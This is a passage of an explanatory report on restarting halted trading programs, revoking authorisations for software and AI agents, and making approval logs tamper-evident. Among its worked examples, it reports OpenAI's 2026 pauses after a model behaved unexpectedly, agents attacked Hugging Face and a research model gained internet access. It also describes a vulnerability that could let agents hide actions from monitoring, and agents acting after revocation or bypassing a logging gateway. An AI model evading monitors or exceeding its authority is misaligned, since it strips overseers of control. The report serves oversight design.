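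RTS 6 requires a designated member of staff to re-enable a system after an execution throttle disables it, but does not specify what that person should check. If the repair substantially updates the algorithm, the person who authorises deployments must approve the algorithm again. A firm that restarts the program unchanged, perhaps because it blames a bad data feed, may need neither a new deployment approval nor a review of a material change. Firms' own policies should therefore require approval for every restart after a suspected fault.

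Suppose that on Tuesday 1 December 2026, Tom Reyes tells the trading program to sell 40,000 shares. When the sale is complete, a fault makes the program start it again, and then a third time. Each repeat is a new parent order of an acceptable size, so only the $5 million daily total stops the selling, after 96,000 shares. Anna Holt, the risk manager, pauses the program. The firm has sold 56,000 shares more than it intended, and Reyes and Holt first have to decide whether to buy them back. Before approving a restart, Holt should see five things:

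- The cause. The program no longer recognises the exchange's message that a sale is complete, and staff have reproduced the fault on a test system. If they cannot find the cause, Holt might still allow a restart, but only with limits so low that the firm could easily absorb a repeat.
- The fix. Holt needs to know what changed, who changed it and who reviewed it, with proof that the new version is on every machine.
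- The test. Staff replay the messages from 1 December, and the program sells 40,000 shares and stops. They also put the fault back to check that a new alert detects it.
- Reduced limits. For the first two days, the program may send 500 shares an order and $250,000 of orders a day. At $50 a share, a repeat of the fault could then sell at most 5,000 shares instead of 96,000. Returning to the old limits needs a separate approval.
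- Monitoring. A named person watches the program and pauses it if it sells even one order more than planned.

The approval record should include the stop as well as the restart, with the time, the reason and the person who ordered it. Without that entry, a later reviewer might see only an unexplained fall in the limit.

Anyone who monitors the program should be able to pause it alone, without being punished for a false alarm, but restarting it should require an independent approver. Reyes can calculate what each hour of delay costs him, while Holt can only estimate the chance of another failure, which puts pressure on her to approve too soon. She can approve a restart under the reduced limits instead of refusing outright.

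### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped and restarted several of its own systems in 2026. It disclosed one case on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had paused access to a model built to work alone for long periods because, during limited internal use, the model behaved in ways the company's tests had not anticipated.

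The account covers most of Holt's list. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, identified this as a contributing cause, and trained the model to do better. It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Access resumed on a limited basis.

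OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same action on each replay, so an uneventful replay might be luck. The company does not state how many replays it ran or how many misses would have kept the model switched off.

The August pauses affected training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company slowed work on Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Separately, OpenAI was dealing with a July incident in which its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

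OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

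Another pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training of the most capable models resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it restarted | Published basis for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Several weeks before 20 July | New safeguards caught more unwanted actions in replays |
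| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned training run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training of the most capable models | 1 October | Internet access barred; flaws found in break-out tests fixed |

None of these accounts gives the name or role of the person who approved a stop or a restart. On the long-running model, OpenAI writes only that "we concluded" limited access could return. The criteria are clearer for stopping than for restarting. The Preparedness Framework has a written definition of the critical level, so a reader can at least compare the decision of 7 August with it. For the restarts, OpenAI lists the kinds of safeguards it added but not the threshold they had to meet. It may well have fuller records internally. If it published the approver's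 job title and a measurable condition for each restart, outsiders would learn much more without OpenAI naming any employee.

OpenAI did restart in stages, much as Holt would with reduced limits. After the Hugging Face incident, it reviewed research workloads one by one before letting them resume. OpenAI refers to the "great cost" of this caution and to delays to research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts who put the computing cost of investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million, excluding the cost of the delayed training.

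Under OpenAI's rule for its most serious monitoring alerts, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that an alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because it risks an unnecessary pause rather than a late one when the teams are uncertain. However, it is slow by trading standards. OpenAI aims to issue such an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up a concern, so if both steps took the full time, the activity could continue for an hour, which is longer than Knight's router ran.

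False stops also affect customers. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitoring may interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops, and their software has to handle any unfinished work. User review is more convenient, but it lets the person who wants the task done approve the restart, much as if Reyes could restart his own trading program.

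Outside checks on the repairs were still incomplete in October. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

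## Revoking an authorisation and proving that it took effect

Pausing a program leaves its approved limits in force. If the selling program restarts, it may again send orders for up to 8,000 shares, because Anna Holt's approval runs until 12 January 2027. To end that permission sooner, somebody has to revoke the approval, and the revocation has to reach every enforcement point that applies the limit.

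Suppose that on Thursday 5 November 2026, Holt finds an error in the study of past trades that supported the limit. Orders above about 1,000 shares can move the price sharply, not just those above 10,000 as the study had found. At 10:00 she revokes version 2 of ORD-17, so the fallback limit of 500 shares should apply. The program sends its orders through four servers, each with its own enforcement point.

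### The procedure

1. Someone with the right to revoke takes the decision. For this limit, that means Holt, her deputy or the head of compliance, and any of them can act alone.
2. That person signs an order to revoke.
3. Software delivers the order to every enforcement point on a list that the firm keeps up to date.
4. Each enforcement point replaces the revoked limit with the fallback limit.
5. If the program has passed authority on to others, the firm works out who else loses it.
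6. Staff deal with actions already under way, such as orders waiting in the market.
7. Each enforcement point confirms the change, and somebody checks that nothing has got past it.

In the Mandato design for signed mandates, the principal or a supervising role signs the revocation, which refers to the mandate by its identifier. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) also gives each revocation a sequence number and an effective time. Without the sequence number, a server that received a delayed copy of the original approval after the revocation might restore the 8,000-share limit.

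When a firm revokes an authorisation for an agent that deals with other companies, it should also tell those companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on software agents, explains that under common law a revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not necessarily its apparent authority. If a company has presented its purchasing agent as authorised, a supplier who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation can still hold the company to the purchase. Under the proposal, the supplier's own system would receive each revocation and then refuse the order.

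### What a delay costs

Suppose each enforcement point fetches a list of revoked limits every 30 seconds. One that fetched the list just before 10:00 will keep applying the 8,000-share limit for almost 30 seconds. At two full-size orders a second, a malfunctioning program could send 60 orders worth $24 million in total in that time. This worst case is plausible because people often revoke a limit when something already looks wrong.

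The $5 million daily total limits the damage to 12 orders worth $4.8 million, or fewer if the program has already traded that day. But the four enforcement points have to share one running total. If each kept its own, each could pass 12 orders, for a total of $19.2 million.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) generalises the calculation. Under time-based methods, the number of actions an agent can take after a revocation is at most its speed multiplied by the delay. Parakhin instead proposes authorisations that each cover a fixed number of actions, *n*, after which the agent has to request another. After a revocation, the agent can then take at most *n* more actions, however fast it works. If each authorisation covered four orders, the trading program could send no more than $1.6 million after a revocation, but at full speed it would need a new authorisation every two seconds.

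Parakhin simulated an agent that took 100 actions per time step. After revocation, the agent took 6,000 more actions if its authorisation expired after 60 steps, 2,400 if it was checked periodically, 500 if notice of the revocation took five steps to arrive, and 50 if it was limited to 50 actions. These results match the formulas exactly, as expected when the simulated agent works at constant speed. In another simulation, with slower agents, the action limit lost its advantage. It allowed about 32 actions, compared with 30 under expiry and 15 with direct notice.

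A count also needs an expiry time, because a purchasing agent that bought one item a day would take 50 days to use up 50 purchases. Nor does a count limit the harm of each action, and Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging actions.

### Expiry, lists and live checks

An enforcement point can learn of a revocation in several ways. With short expiry, Holt's approval still runs for three months, but each enforcement point must keep renewing a copy that lasts only a few minutes. With a revocation list, the enforcement point regularly fetches the identifiers of everything revoked. With a live check, it queries a central server about every order. The table applies each method to the trading program and leaves out the daily total.

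| Method | Contact with the source | Longest delay | Full-size orders in that time | If the source is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute expiry | One renewal every five minutes | Five minutes | 600, worth $240 million | Permission runs out within five minutes, even if nobody revoked it |
| List fetched every 30 seconds | One fetch every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60, worth $24 million | The old list stays in use unless a rule forbids it |
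| Live check | One question per order | The time a reply takes | One at most, if replies take under half a second | The enforcement point must refuse every order or let every order through |

Website certificates offer decades of experience with all three. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site, and the authority that issued it should revoke it if somebody steals the site's secret key. ISRG's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* announced that Let's Encrypt, a very large certificate authority, would end live checks in August 2025 and publish only lists. According to *The Slow Death of OCSP*, a post on the Let's Encrypt community forum, Let's Encrypt's servers had been answering about 12 billion checks a day, while browsers either skipped the check or made it in a way that gave no protection.

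Website owners could have insisted on the check, but few did. Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* explains that doing so would have made a site depend on a server its owner did not control. Let's Encrypt has since introduced certificates that last six days. heise online's *Let's Encrypt* reports that these contain no address for a revocation list or a live check, so expiry replaces revocation.

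The trading firm is better placed to use live checks, because it needs only two a second and owns the server that handles them. But the server can still fail, and a six-day expiry time would be far too long for such a fast program.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a very short expiry period for systems in which agents create other agents. The parent agent issues a signed message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. Each agent below it must attach a heartbeat no more than 30 seconds old to every request. The enforcement point checks the signature and age with a stored key and its own clock, so it needs no network connection to a central authority. When an operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop and every agent below it loses access within about 40 seconds.

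Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, compares this 40-second limit with tokens that last an hour and reports a 90-fold improvement. Most of that comes from the choice of comparison, since the improvement over five-minute certificates is 7.5-fold. The more distinctive advantage is that the limit still holds when the enforcement point is cut off from the network.

In a test with five language-model agents, Deochake shut down the parent and let the others continue. With hour-long tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for nearly an hour. With heartbeats on a shorter setting, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, shutting down the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

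The method depends on accurate clocks. If the enforcement point's clock is 30 seconds slow, it accepts expired heartbeats and the delay grows from 40 seconds to 70. If the clock is fast, the enforcement point refuses legitimate requests. Someone who steals the parent's signing key can keep producing heartbeats until each enforcement point receives an instruction over the network to reject that key.

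### Refusing when the information is old

An enforcement point that loses its connection has no record of anything revoked since its list was last updated, so it may allow actions that are no longer authorised. Racioppi therefore has enforcement points refuse every action once their revocation data exceeds a set age.

With a fetch every 30 seconds and a bound of 90 seconds, an enforcement point cut off from the source can apply a revoked limit for up to 90 seconds instead of indefinitely. That is still time for 180 full-size orders worth $72 million if no total limit applies. A bound of 30 seconds would cut this to 60 orders, but a single failed fetch would then halt trading. If one fetch in a hundred failed, each enforcement point would halt about eight times in a trading day of six and a half hours, for 30 seconds each time. With the 90-second bound, three fetches in a row would have to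 fail, which would happen about once in five years if failures were independent. (They usually are not, because one broken connection makes every fetch fail until somebody repairs it.)

Fetching more often is better than loosening the bound. If the system fetches every ten seconds and the bound is 30 seconds, the source again has three chances to answer. Revocation is then delayed by up to ten seconds when the system is connected and up to 30 when it is cut off. This requires three times as many messages.

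Deochake's simulations show the same trade-off. When the network lost 10% of heartbeats, enforcement points refused 1.11% of legitimate requests with a maximum age of 10 seconds, compared with 0.15% at 30 seconds.

Liu, Yu and Zhang simulated ten revocation methods on 1,000 enforcement points, with a fifth of them deliberately deprived of news:

- Live checks that refused on error cost 20% of legitimate availability and took 600 messages per enforcement point.
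- Fetching a signed log took six messages and cost no availability, but about 51 revoked calls got through at each enforcement point.
- Sending the revocation directly, with a separate route to repair missed deliveries, took eight messages and let through fewer than one.

When half the enforcement points received no news, the last method needed 9.5 messages, above the maximum of 8.1 the researchers had set in advance. These results come from models of each method's behaviour, not tests of real products.

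The firm could have its enforcement points apply the 500-share fallback limit when their data is too old, instead of refusing everything. A program reducing a dangerous position could then continue in small amounts.

### Authority passed on to other agents

Suppose the purchasing agent has let a delivery agent book couriers for up to $30 a trip, and the facilities department's agent has separately let it book them for up to $20. The company then withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation.

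If the software cuts off every agent below the withdrawn delegation, it also stops deliveries for the facilities department, which has withdrawn nothing. But if it searches only its own company's systems, it will miss any agent at a courier company to which the delivery agent has passed authority.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. If *G* is the network of delegations and *e* is the one withdrawn, the answer is

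reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*),

where "reach" means every agent connected to a trusted starting point by an unbroken chain of valid delegations. An agent loses its authority only if every such chain passed through *e*. In the example, withdrawing the purchasing agent's delegation leaves the delivery agent with its chain through facilities.

Software has to process simultaneous revocations together. If both departments withdraw their delegations at the same moment and the software checks each withdrawal separately, each check finds that the delivery agent still has another chain of delegation. The software then removes no authority, even though no valid delegation is left.

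In a replay of 500 runs of agent workflows built with LangGraph, a programming framework, there were 320 cases where cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation would have disabled a shared agent that still had valid authority. The exact rule kept the agent enabled in all 320. The workflows came from a small selection, so this does not establish how often the problem arises in companies. The rule also assumes that either delegation alone is enough. If company policy requires both departments to approve the delivery agent, withdrawing either approval should stop it.

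An agent that still has authority after a revocation may have to work under a different limit. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires an explicit switch to the remaining authority. The delivery agent's cap should therefore fall from $30 to $20. Without the switch, the agent could keep spending under the revoked approval.

### Actions already under way

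Suppose the purchasing agent reserves a $90 chair on Monday and schedules the payment for Tuesday morning. On Monday evening, the company revokes the agent's authority. The agent's software reports that it has cancelled the task, the agent's access token stops working, and its process ends. On Tuesday, the supplier's system still turns the reservation into a sale and charges the card.

Zhu and Wang use a similar case to show that none of these signs proves that a revocation is complete. The cancellation is only a request to stop, a payment already in a queue may not need the token, and jobs on other machines may still be running after one process ends. They propose a fence, which is a check made where an action takes effect that refuses anything relying on the withdrawn authority. For the chair, the payment service would check the agent's authority again on Tuesday instead of relying on Monday's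 check.

The revocation takes place in two steps. A central record first stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the old authority, and then each service puts up its fence. Actions can still get through between the two steps, so the services have to account for each one. The process has three possible outcomes:

- quiescent, meaning that the old authority can no longer cause any new effect;
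- not quiescent, meaning that some live path remains;
- indeterminate, meaning that evidence is missing.

If a supplier's system offers no way to block the payment, check its status or confirm that it has ended, the company cannot know the outcome, however long it waits.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still took effect in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in the one that only withdrew the authority centrally. It did not take effect in either of the two runs that also added a fence. The tests used no real outside services, so they support the logic of the design more than its practicality.

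Orders already waiting at the exchange may also exceed the fallback limit, so Holt's revocation instruction should state whether staff must cancel them. Revocation does not reverse completed trades, and, as Parakhin points out, an agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents after it loses access to the database.

### Six stages from order to effect

Liu, Yu and Zhang divide a revocation into six stages. The right-hand column applies them to Holt's.

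| Stage | Meaning | For ORD-17 |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The limits database marks version 2 as revoked |
| C1 | The sender has stored the message in a queue | The message is waiting to go out |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged it | The sender's screen shows "delivered" |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it | The message is on the receiver's disk |
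| C4 | Every enforcement point has applied it and issued a receipt | All four servers refuse orders above 500 shares |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a stated period | The exchange received no new order above 500 shares in the next ten minutes |

A revocation is complete only when the issuer has recorded it and every listed enforcement point has reached C4 and satisfies C5. The stages between C0 and C4 are evidence of progress.

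Evidence that ends at C3 cannot establish completion. Two revocations can have identical records up to that stage but different outcomes. In one, the receiver passes the message to every enforcement point, and they refuse all the forbidden actions. In the other, the message never reaches one enforcement point, and a forbidden action takes effect there. Software that uses only the records up to C3 must give the same result for both, however well it analyses them. It will therefore either wrongly report the second revocation as complete or fail to certify the first.

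The argument does not hold if the firm can rely on a further guarantee, such as delivery within a known time or enforcement points that refuse when they have received no recent update. If all four of Holt's servers reliably refuse once their data is 30 seconds old, and their clocks are right, she can wait 30 seconds and know that none still applies the old limit. But she would also need to test that the refusal rule works on every server.

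### The test on 16 machines

To show the gap in a working system, the researchers set up 16 cloud servers, including eight enforcement points. Keycloak, a widely available login manager, sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for passing it to four enforcement points. The researchers then sent 225 calls, 113 to the first receiver's enforcement points and 112 to the second's. Each call would create a file or add a row to a database.

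With everything working, the enforcement points refused all 225 calls. The researchers then blocked the connection between the second receiver and its four enforcement points. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the records were complete up to C3, but all 112 calls assigned to its enforcement points (49.78% of the total) took effect. After the researchers removed the block, the enforcement points again refused every call.

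They ran this comparison 30 times, then set up another 16 servers and ran it 30 more times, with the same result each time. They counted effects by inspecting the files and the database directly instead of relying on the enforcement points' responses.

Another test used an agent that could choose its own next step, built on the language model gpt-4.1-mini. The researchers revoked its authority after its first tool call, in 20 runs with normal delivery and 20 with the fault. With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls, which all failed, and no files or databases changed. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, which all went through and caused 145 changes to files and databases.

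The difference between 31 and 344 calls partly reflects how the agent responded to refusals, so it does not measure the size of the fault. The agent also completed only four of 60 tasks across all the conditions. The test therefore shows that an agent can keep changing things after a supposedly successful revocation, but not how much damage a more capable agent would do.

The 49.78% figure comes from the layout of the experiment. The researchers placed the fault between one receiver and its enforcement points, and that receiver accounted for 112 of the 225 calls. If it had been responsible for two enforcement points instead of four, the figure would have been about half as large. The 60 identical results confirm that the set-up was repeatable, but do not show how often such faults occur in practice.

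The verdict also covers only the enforcement points, calls and time window that the researchers listed. An unlisted ninth enforcement point could have kept accepting calls without changing the verdict.

### What the revocation record must contain

The researchers' monitoring software classifies a revocation as complete for the listed scope, partial, indeterminate or violated. They tested it on eight cases, only one of which was truly complete. A rule that counted a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it wrongly reported success in the other seven cases. A rule that waited for a receipt from every enforcement point did so in five. The full rule made no false reports of success, but the researchers had written both the rule and the cases.

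A record for Holt's revocation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Revoked | ORD-17, version 2 (8,000 shares); fallback limit of 500 shares |
| Revoked by | Anna Holt, market risk manager |
| Reason | Error in the study of past trades |
| Effective | 5 November 2026, 10:00:00 New York time |
| Enforcement points expected | Servers A, B, C and D, from the list of 2 November |
| Receipts | A, B and C at 10:00:01, D at 10:00:27; each reports 500 shares in force |
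| Waiting orders | One for 6,000 shares; cancelled at 10:00:40 after 1,500 had traded |
| Authority passed on | None |
| Period and source checked | 10:00:00 to 10:10:00, the exchange's record of new orders |
| Result | Three orders of 2,000 shares each passed through D before 10:00:27; no order above 500 shares after that |
| Verdict | Violated; limit in force on all four servers from 10:00:27 |

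A record containing only "sent 10:00:00, received 10:00:01" would omit the three orders, worth $300,000. The verdict stays "violated" even though server D did receive the revocation, because receiving it late does not undo the trades.

Before revoking a limit, a firm has to list the enforcement points that should send receipts. If it only collects the receipts that arrive, it will not notice that one is missing. Each receipt should include the value now in force, since a server can receive the message and still apply the old limit of 8,000 shares.

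Ten minutes without a large order is weak evidence that the revocation took effect if the program had no reason to send one. Three of the agent's 20 normal runs ended without another call after the revocation, and the paper reports these separately instead of counting them as successful refusals. Holt's firm could test the revocation directly by sending an order for 501 shares through each server with the exchange connection switched off.

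### Running a revocation drill

Certificate authorities may have to revoke thousands of certificates at short notice. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* describes a requirement that authorities trusted by its Firefox browser maintain and test a plan for this. Outside assessors check that the plan is documented, that tests show it to be feasible, and that the authority improves it after testing. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), an industry body, proposed adding a yearly test to its own baseline requirements.

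In *MRSP 3.0*, a mailing-list discussion of Mozilla's policy, one certificate authority objected to revoking customers' working certificates just as a test, which its contracts did not provide for. Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* allows discussion exercises, simulations, parallel testing and test environments for testing, none of which involve revoking active certificates.

That protects customers, but a discussion exercise would not have found the fault in the 16-machine test, which lay between a receiver and its enforcement points. A trading firm can test the real route more safely by creating a dummy limit, with its own fallback, for a test stock that no program trades. The drill could run as follows:

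1. Staff install the dummy limit of 8,000 shares on every live enforcement point by the usual route, and confirm that a test order for 501 shares passes. Test orders never leave the firm.
2. Holt's deputy revokes the limit without her help. If the deputy's signing key has expired, the firm should find out now.
3. Before the order goes out, an engineer cuts off server D from revocation messages. The monitoring screen should report the revocation as partial, not complete.
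4. Staff send test orders for 500 and 501 shares through all four servers. A, B and C should accept the smaller order and refuse the larger. D should do the same once its data is older than the bound.
5. The engineer reconnects D, and staff check that it applies the revocation and sends its receipt.
6. Staff record the time from the deputy's decision to the last server's first refusal.

The drill includes the order for 500 shares because a crashed server would also refuse the order for 501. The engineer should cut off a different server each time, and the firm should repeat the drill whenever it adds a server.

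The time in the last step matters most. If the firm assumed a 30-second delay but the drill took four minutes because the deputy could not find the right screen, the possible loss is eight times what the firm assumed, unless a total limit stops the program first. Simplifying the screen may shorten the delay more than fetching the list more often.

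## Letting outsiders check the record

So far, everybody who checks the approval of the 8,000-share limit works for the firm that set it. A supervisor, client or auditor with no reason to trust the firm needs to know whether anybody has altered its records, whether they are complete, and whether they are true.

Suppose an order for 80,000 shares has made a stock's price collapse. Someone at the firm could alter the record of ORD-17 to show an approved limit of 80,000 instead of 8,000. Or they could delete the entry for a temporary increase that nobody should have granted, which would leave the record incomplete even though every remaining entry was genuine. The record could also be complete and unaltered but false, if Anna Holt signed that she had seen the test report when she had read only its title.

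| Method | Altered? | Complete? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver's digital signature | Exposes a change to the signed entry | Does not expose a deleted entry | Shows whose key signed, not what the signer checked |
| Linked hashes with outside timestamps | Exposes changes made after a timestamp | Exposes deletions made after a timestamp | Exposes backdating, but no other false statement |
| Comparison with an exchange's or bank's records | Exposes changed sizes and times of actions | Exposes actions missing from the log | Confirms what the system did, not why somebody approved it |
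| Inspecting the running system and questioning approvers | Exposes a record that differs from the limit in force | Exposes limits with no record | Gives the best evidence of the four methods, but people can lie |

### Hash chains and outside timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

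In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is the hash function. Suppose entry 1 records the pilot limit of 500 shares, entry 2 the limit of 8,000 and entry 3 the temporary increase to 12,000. If somebody later changes 8,000 to 80,000, the hash of entry 2 changes. The hash stored with entry 3 then no longer matches, because it was computed from entry 2's old hash.

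The aiAuthZ gateway keeps a chain like this of its identity checks and tool decisions. As Kodathala describes it, each row also has a sequence number. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break and whether a missing number or an altered row caused it. The gateway can also delete personal data without breaking the chain. It erases the encrypted contents of old rows but keeps the rows themselves, whose hashes do not depend on those contents.

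Anyone who controls the whole database can still defeat the chain by changing entry 2 and recalculating every later hash. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short entries in seconds. The new chain is consistent, so the fraud can be detected only if somebody outside has kept one of the old hashes.

An outside timestamp provides that copy:

1. At regular intervals, the firm sends its latest hash to a timestamp authority, a separate organisation that offers this service.
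2. The authority adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. It receives only 32 bytes and learns nothing about the firm's limits.
3. Later, an auditor recalculates the chain from the firm's log and compares the result with the hash the authority signed.

The firm can no longer change anything recorded before the timestamp without causing a mismatch. Backdating also becomes difficult. If Holt writes an approval on 5 November and dates it 12 October, the October timestamps will not cover it.

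Racioppi plans to use ordinary timestamps in Mandato at first and "qualified" ones later. Under EU law, a qualified timestamp creates a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since, so anyone who disputes either has to prove otherwise. It creates no presumption that the data was true. The design also lets a principal approve an action after the event, but only by adding a new entry, so an auditor can see that the approval came late.

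The firm can still delete an entry before the next timestamp. Suppose timestamps are hourly. At 10:05 someone raises the limit to 80,000 shares, and at 10:20 a disastrous order goes out. At 10:40 they remove the entry for the increase and rebuild the chain, and at 11:00 the authority timestamps the altered chain. Racioppi concedes this weakness and suggests shorter intervals or a second party that signs each entry. A timestamp every ten seconds would leave hardly any time for a cover-up, but the firm would need 8,640 a day instead of 24.

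### One entry among a million

A hash chain makes it awkward for an outsider to check a single approval. To connect that approval to a timestamp, the auditor may need every later entry up to the timestamped hash. If the log has a million entries of 500 bytes each, that could mean obtaining 500 megabytes of other people's records.

To solve this with a Merkle tree, the firm hashes every entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. The timestamp authority then signs the root.

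Take a log of eight entries, in which entry 5 is Holt's approval. To prove that it is in the tree, the firm gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 6, the combined hash of entries 7 and 8, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. The auditor then makes four calculations:

1. Hash entry 5.
2. Join the result to the hash of entry 6, and hash the pair. This covers entries 5 and 6.
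3. Join that to the combined hash of entries 7 and 8, and hash again. This covers entries 5 to 8.
4. Join the combined hash of entries 1 to 4 to that, and hash once more. This should give the root.

If the result equals the signed root, entry 5 was in the log when the authority signed it. The auditor does not see the contents of the other seven entries.

Each extra level of the tree adds one hash to the proof and doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, plus the entry itself and its position.

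This is called an inclusion proof, and it shows only that an entry is present. The firm could prove that Holt approved 8,000 shares without disclosing a later entry that raised the limit to 80,000. To rule out a later entry, the auditor needs the full log or a tree sorted by limit and version. In a sorted tree, the firm can show that the last version of ORD-17 is directly next to the first version of ORD-18, so no version comes between them. This works only if someone checks that the whole tree is in order.

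### Witnesses and receipts

A firm could also keep two logs, each with its own timestamps, and show one to its auditor and the other to its supervisor. An ordinary timestamp authority would not detect this, because it signs whatever hash it receives without checking how that hash relates to the previous one.

An independent witness makes that check. It keeps the last root it signed, and when the firm sends a new one, it requires a proof that the new tree contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. It signs the new root only if the proof is correct. The proof is about as small as an inclusion proof. If outsiders accept only roots signed by at least two of three witnesses, the firm can't maintain two different logs unless at least one witness cheats. The witnesses should have no reason to help the firm do this, so an affiliate of the firm would be a poor choice.

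Holt, the approver, can act as a simpler kind of witness if the system gives her a receipt for every approval, because she can then show that an entry has disappeared. Kodathala's gateway issues receipts for users' messages as QR codes containing a keyed check value. In tests with 25 receipts for each type of handling, an average of 94% still verified after steps such as compression, resizing and screenshots, while a conventional digital signature on the image file failed after any such change. None of the 25 forgeries made with the wrong key passed. Even untouched QR codes verified only 92% of the time, so the approver should also keep the underlying data.

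The receipt covers the user, the message and a hash of its content, but not the action that followed. Like aiAuthZ's message signatures, it depends on a secret key that the gateway holds. Holt would therefore need a receipt with a public-key signature to prove her case without the firm's help.

### Actions and facts outside the log

A log omits any order that bypasses the system that writes it. Racioppi argues that Mandato's log is complete by design, because tools accept calls only from the proxy that records them. The operator configures those tools, so an auditor who does not trust the operator has to check that they reject calls from anywhere else.

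The best check compares the log with records that somebody else keeps. If the exchange received 1,204 orders from the firm in a day and the log has only 1,201, three orders bypassed the log or somebody deleted their entries. Racioppi intends to measure Mandato similarly, by deliberately causing failures and counting how many of the calls that reach the tools also appear in the log. The target is 100%, and Racioppi would treat any gap as a defect. Outsiders can check the purchasing agent's log against the card statement and suppliers' invoices.

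Firms can also make the log harder to avoid. Kodathala proposes three measures, from weakest to strongest:

- a program that looks for other tools the agent could use instead of the gateway;
- a closed network in which the gateway is the agent's only way out;
- storing every password and access key on the gateway, which uses them only after it has authorised a call.

With the last measure, an agent that finds another route has no credentials to use there. A trading firm could similarly keep its exchange logins only on the enforcement points.

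False entries are harder to detect, because a timestamped log will preserve "average daily volume: 400,000 shares" even if the true figure was 100,000. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) try to make such statements easier to check. Before an agent may take a high-stakes action, their design creates a structured record of the proposed change, the state of the system, the policies that apply, the risk and the limit on what the agent may do. Several independent evaluators, which may be programs or people, then examine it. If an agent wants to shut down a server, for example, the record has to include the server's traffic and the systems that depend on it, not just a statement that the server appears unused.

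An auditor can later repeat the judgement with the same facts. This is an improvement on a log that contains only "approved", and Holt's evidence entry has the same purpose. But He and Yu assume that nobody has compromised the evaluators or the evidence store. An auditor investigating the firm cannot assume this, and should get the trading volume from the exchange.

### Proving compliance without publishing limits

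Firms have good reasons to keep their limits secret. Traders who knew about the 8,000-share cap could recognise the program's orders more easily and trade ahead of them. A dishonest supplier who knew that the purchasing agent pays up to $40 without confirmation could send it invoices for $39.

A hash commitment lets a firm fix a value now and reveal it later. When Holt approves the limit, the firm joins "8,000" to a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. In January, it gives the auditor the limit and the random number. The auditor repeats the calculation and, if the hashes match, can be confident that the firm has not changed the limit since October. Without the random number, anyone could find the limit in seconds by hashing every whole number up to ten million and looking for a match.

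Mandato uses commitments for sensitive values in its log. Commitments would also allow a compromise between secrecy and publication. The firm could publish commitments to all its limits, and an auditor could open a sample in private. The public would have to trust the auditor about the values but could see that the firm had fixed them in advance.

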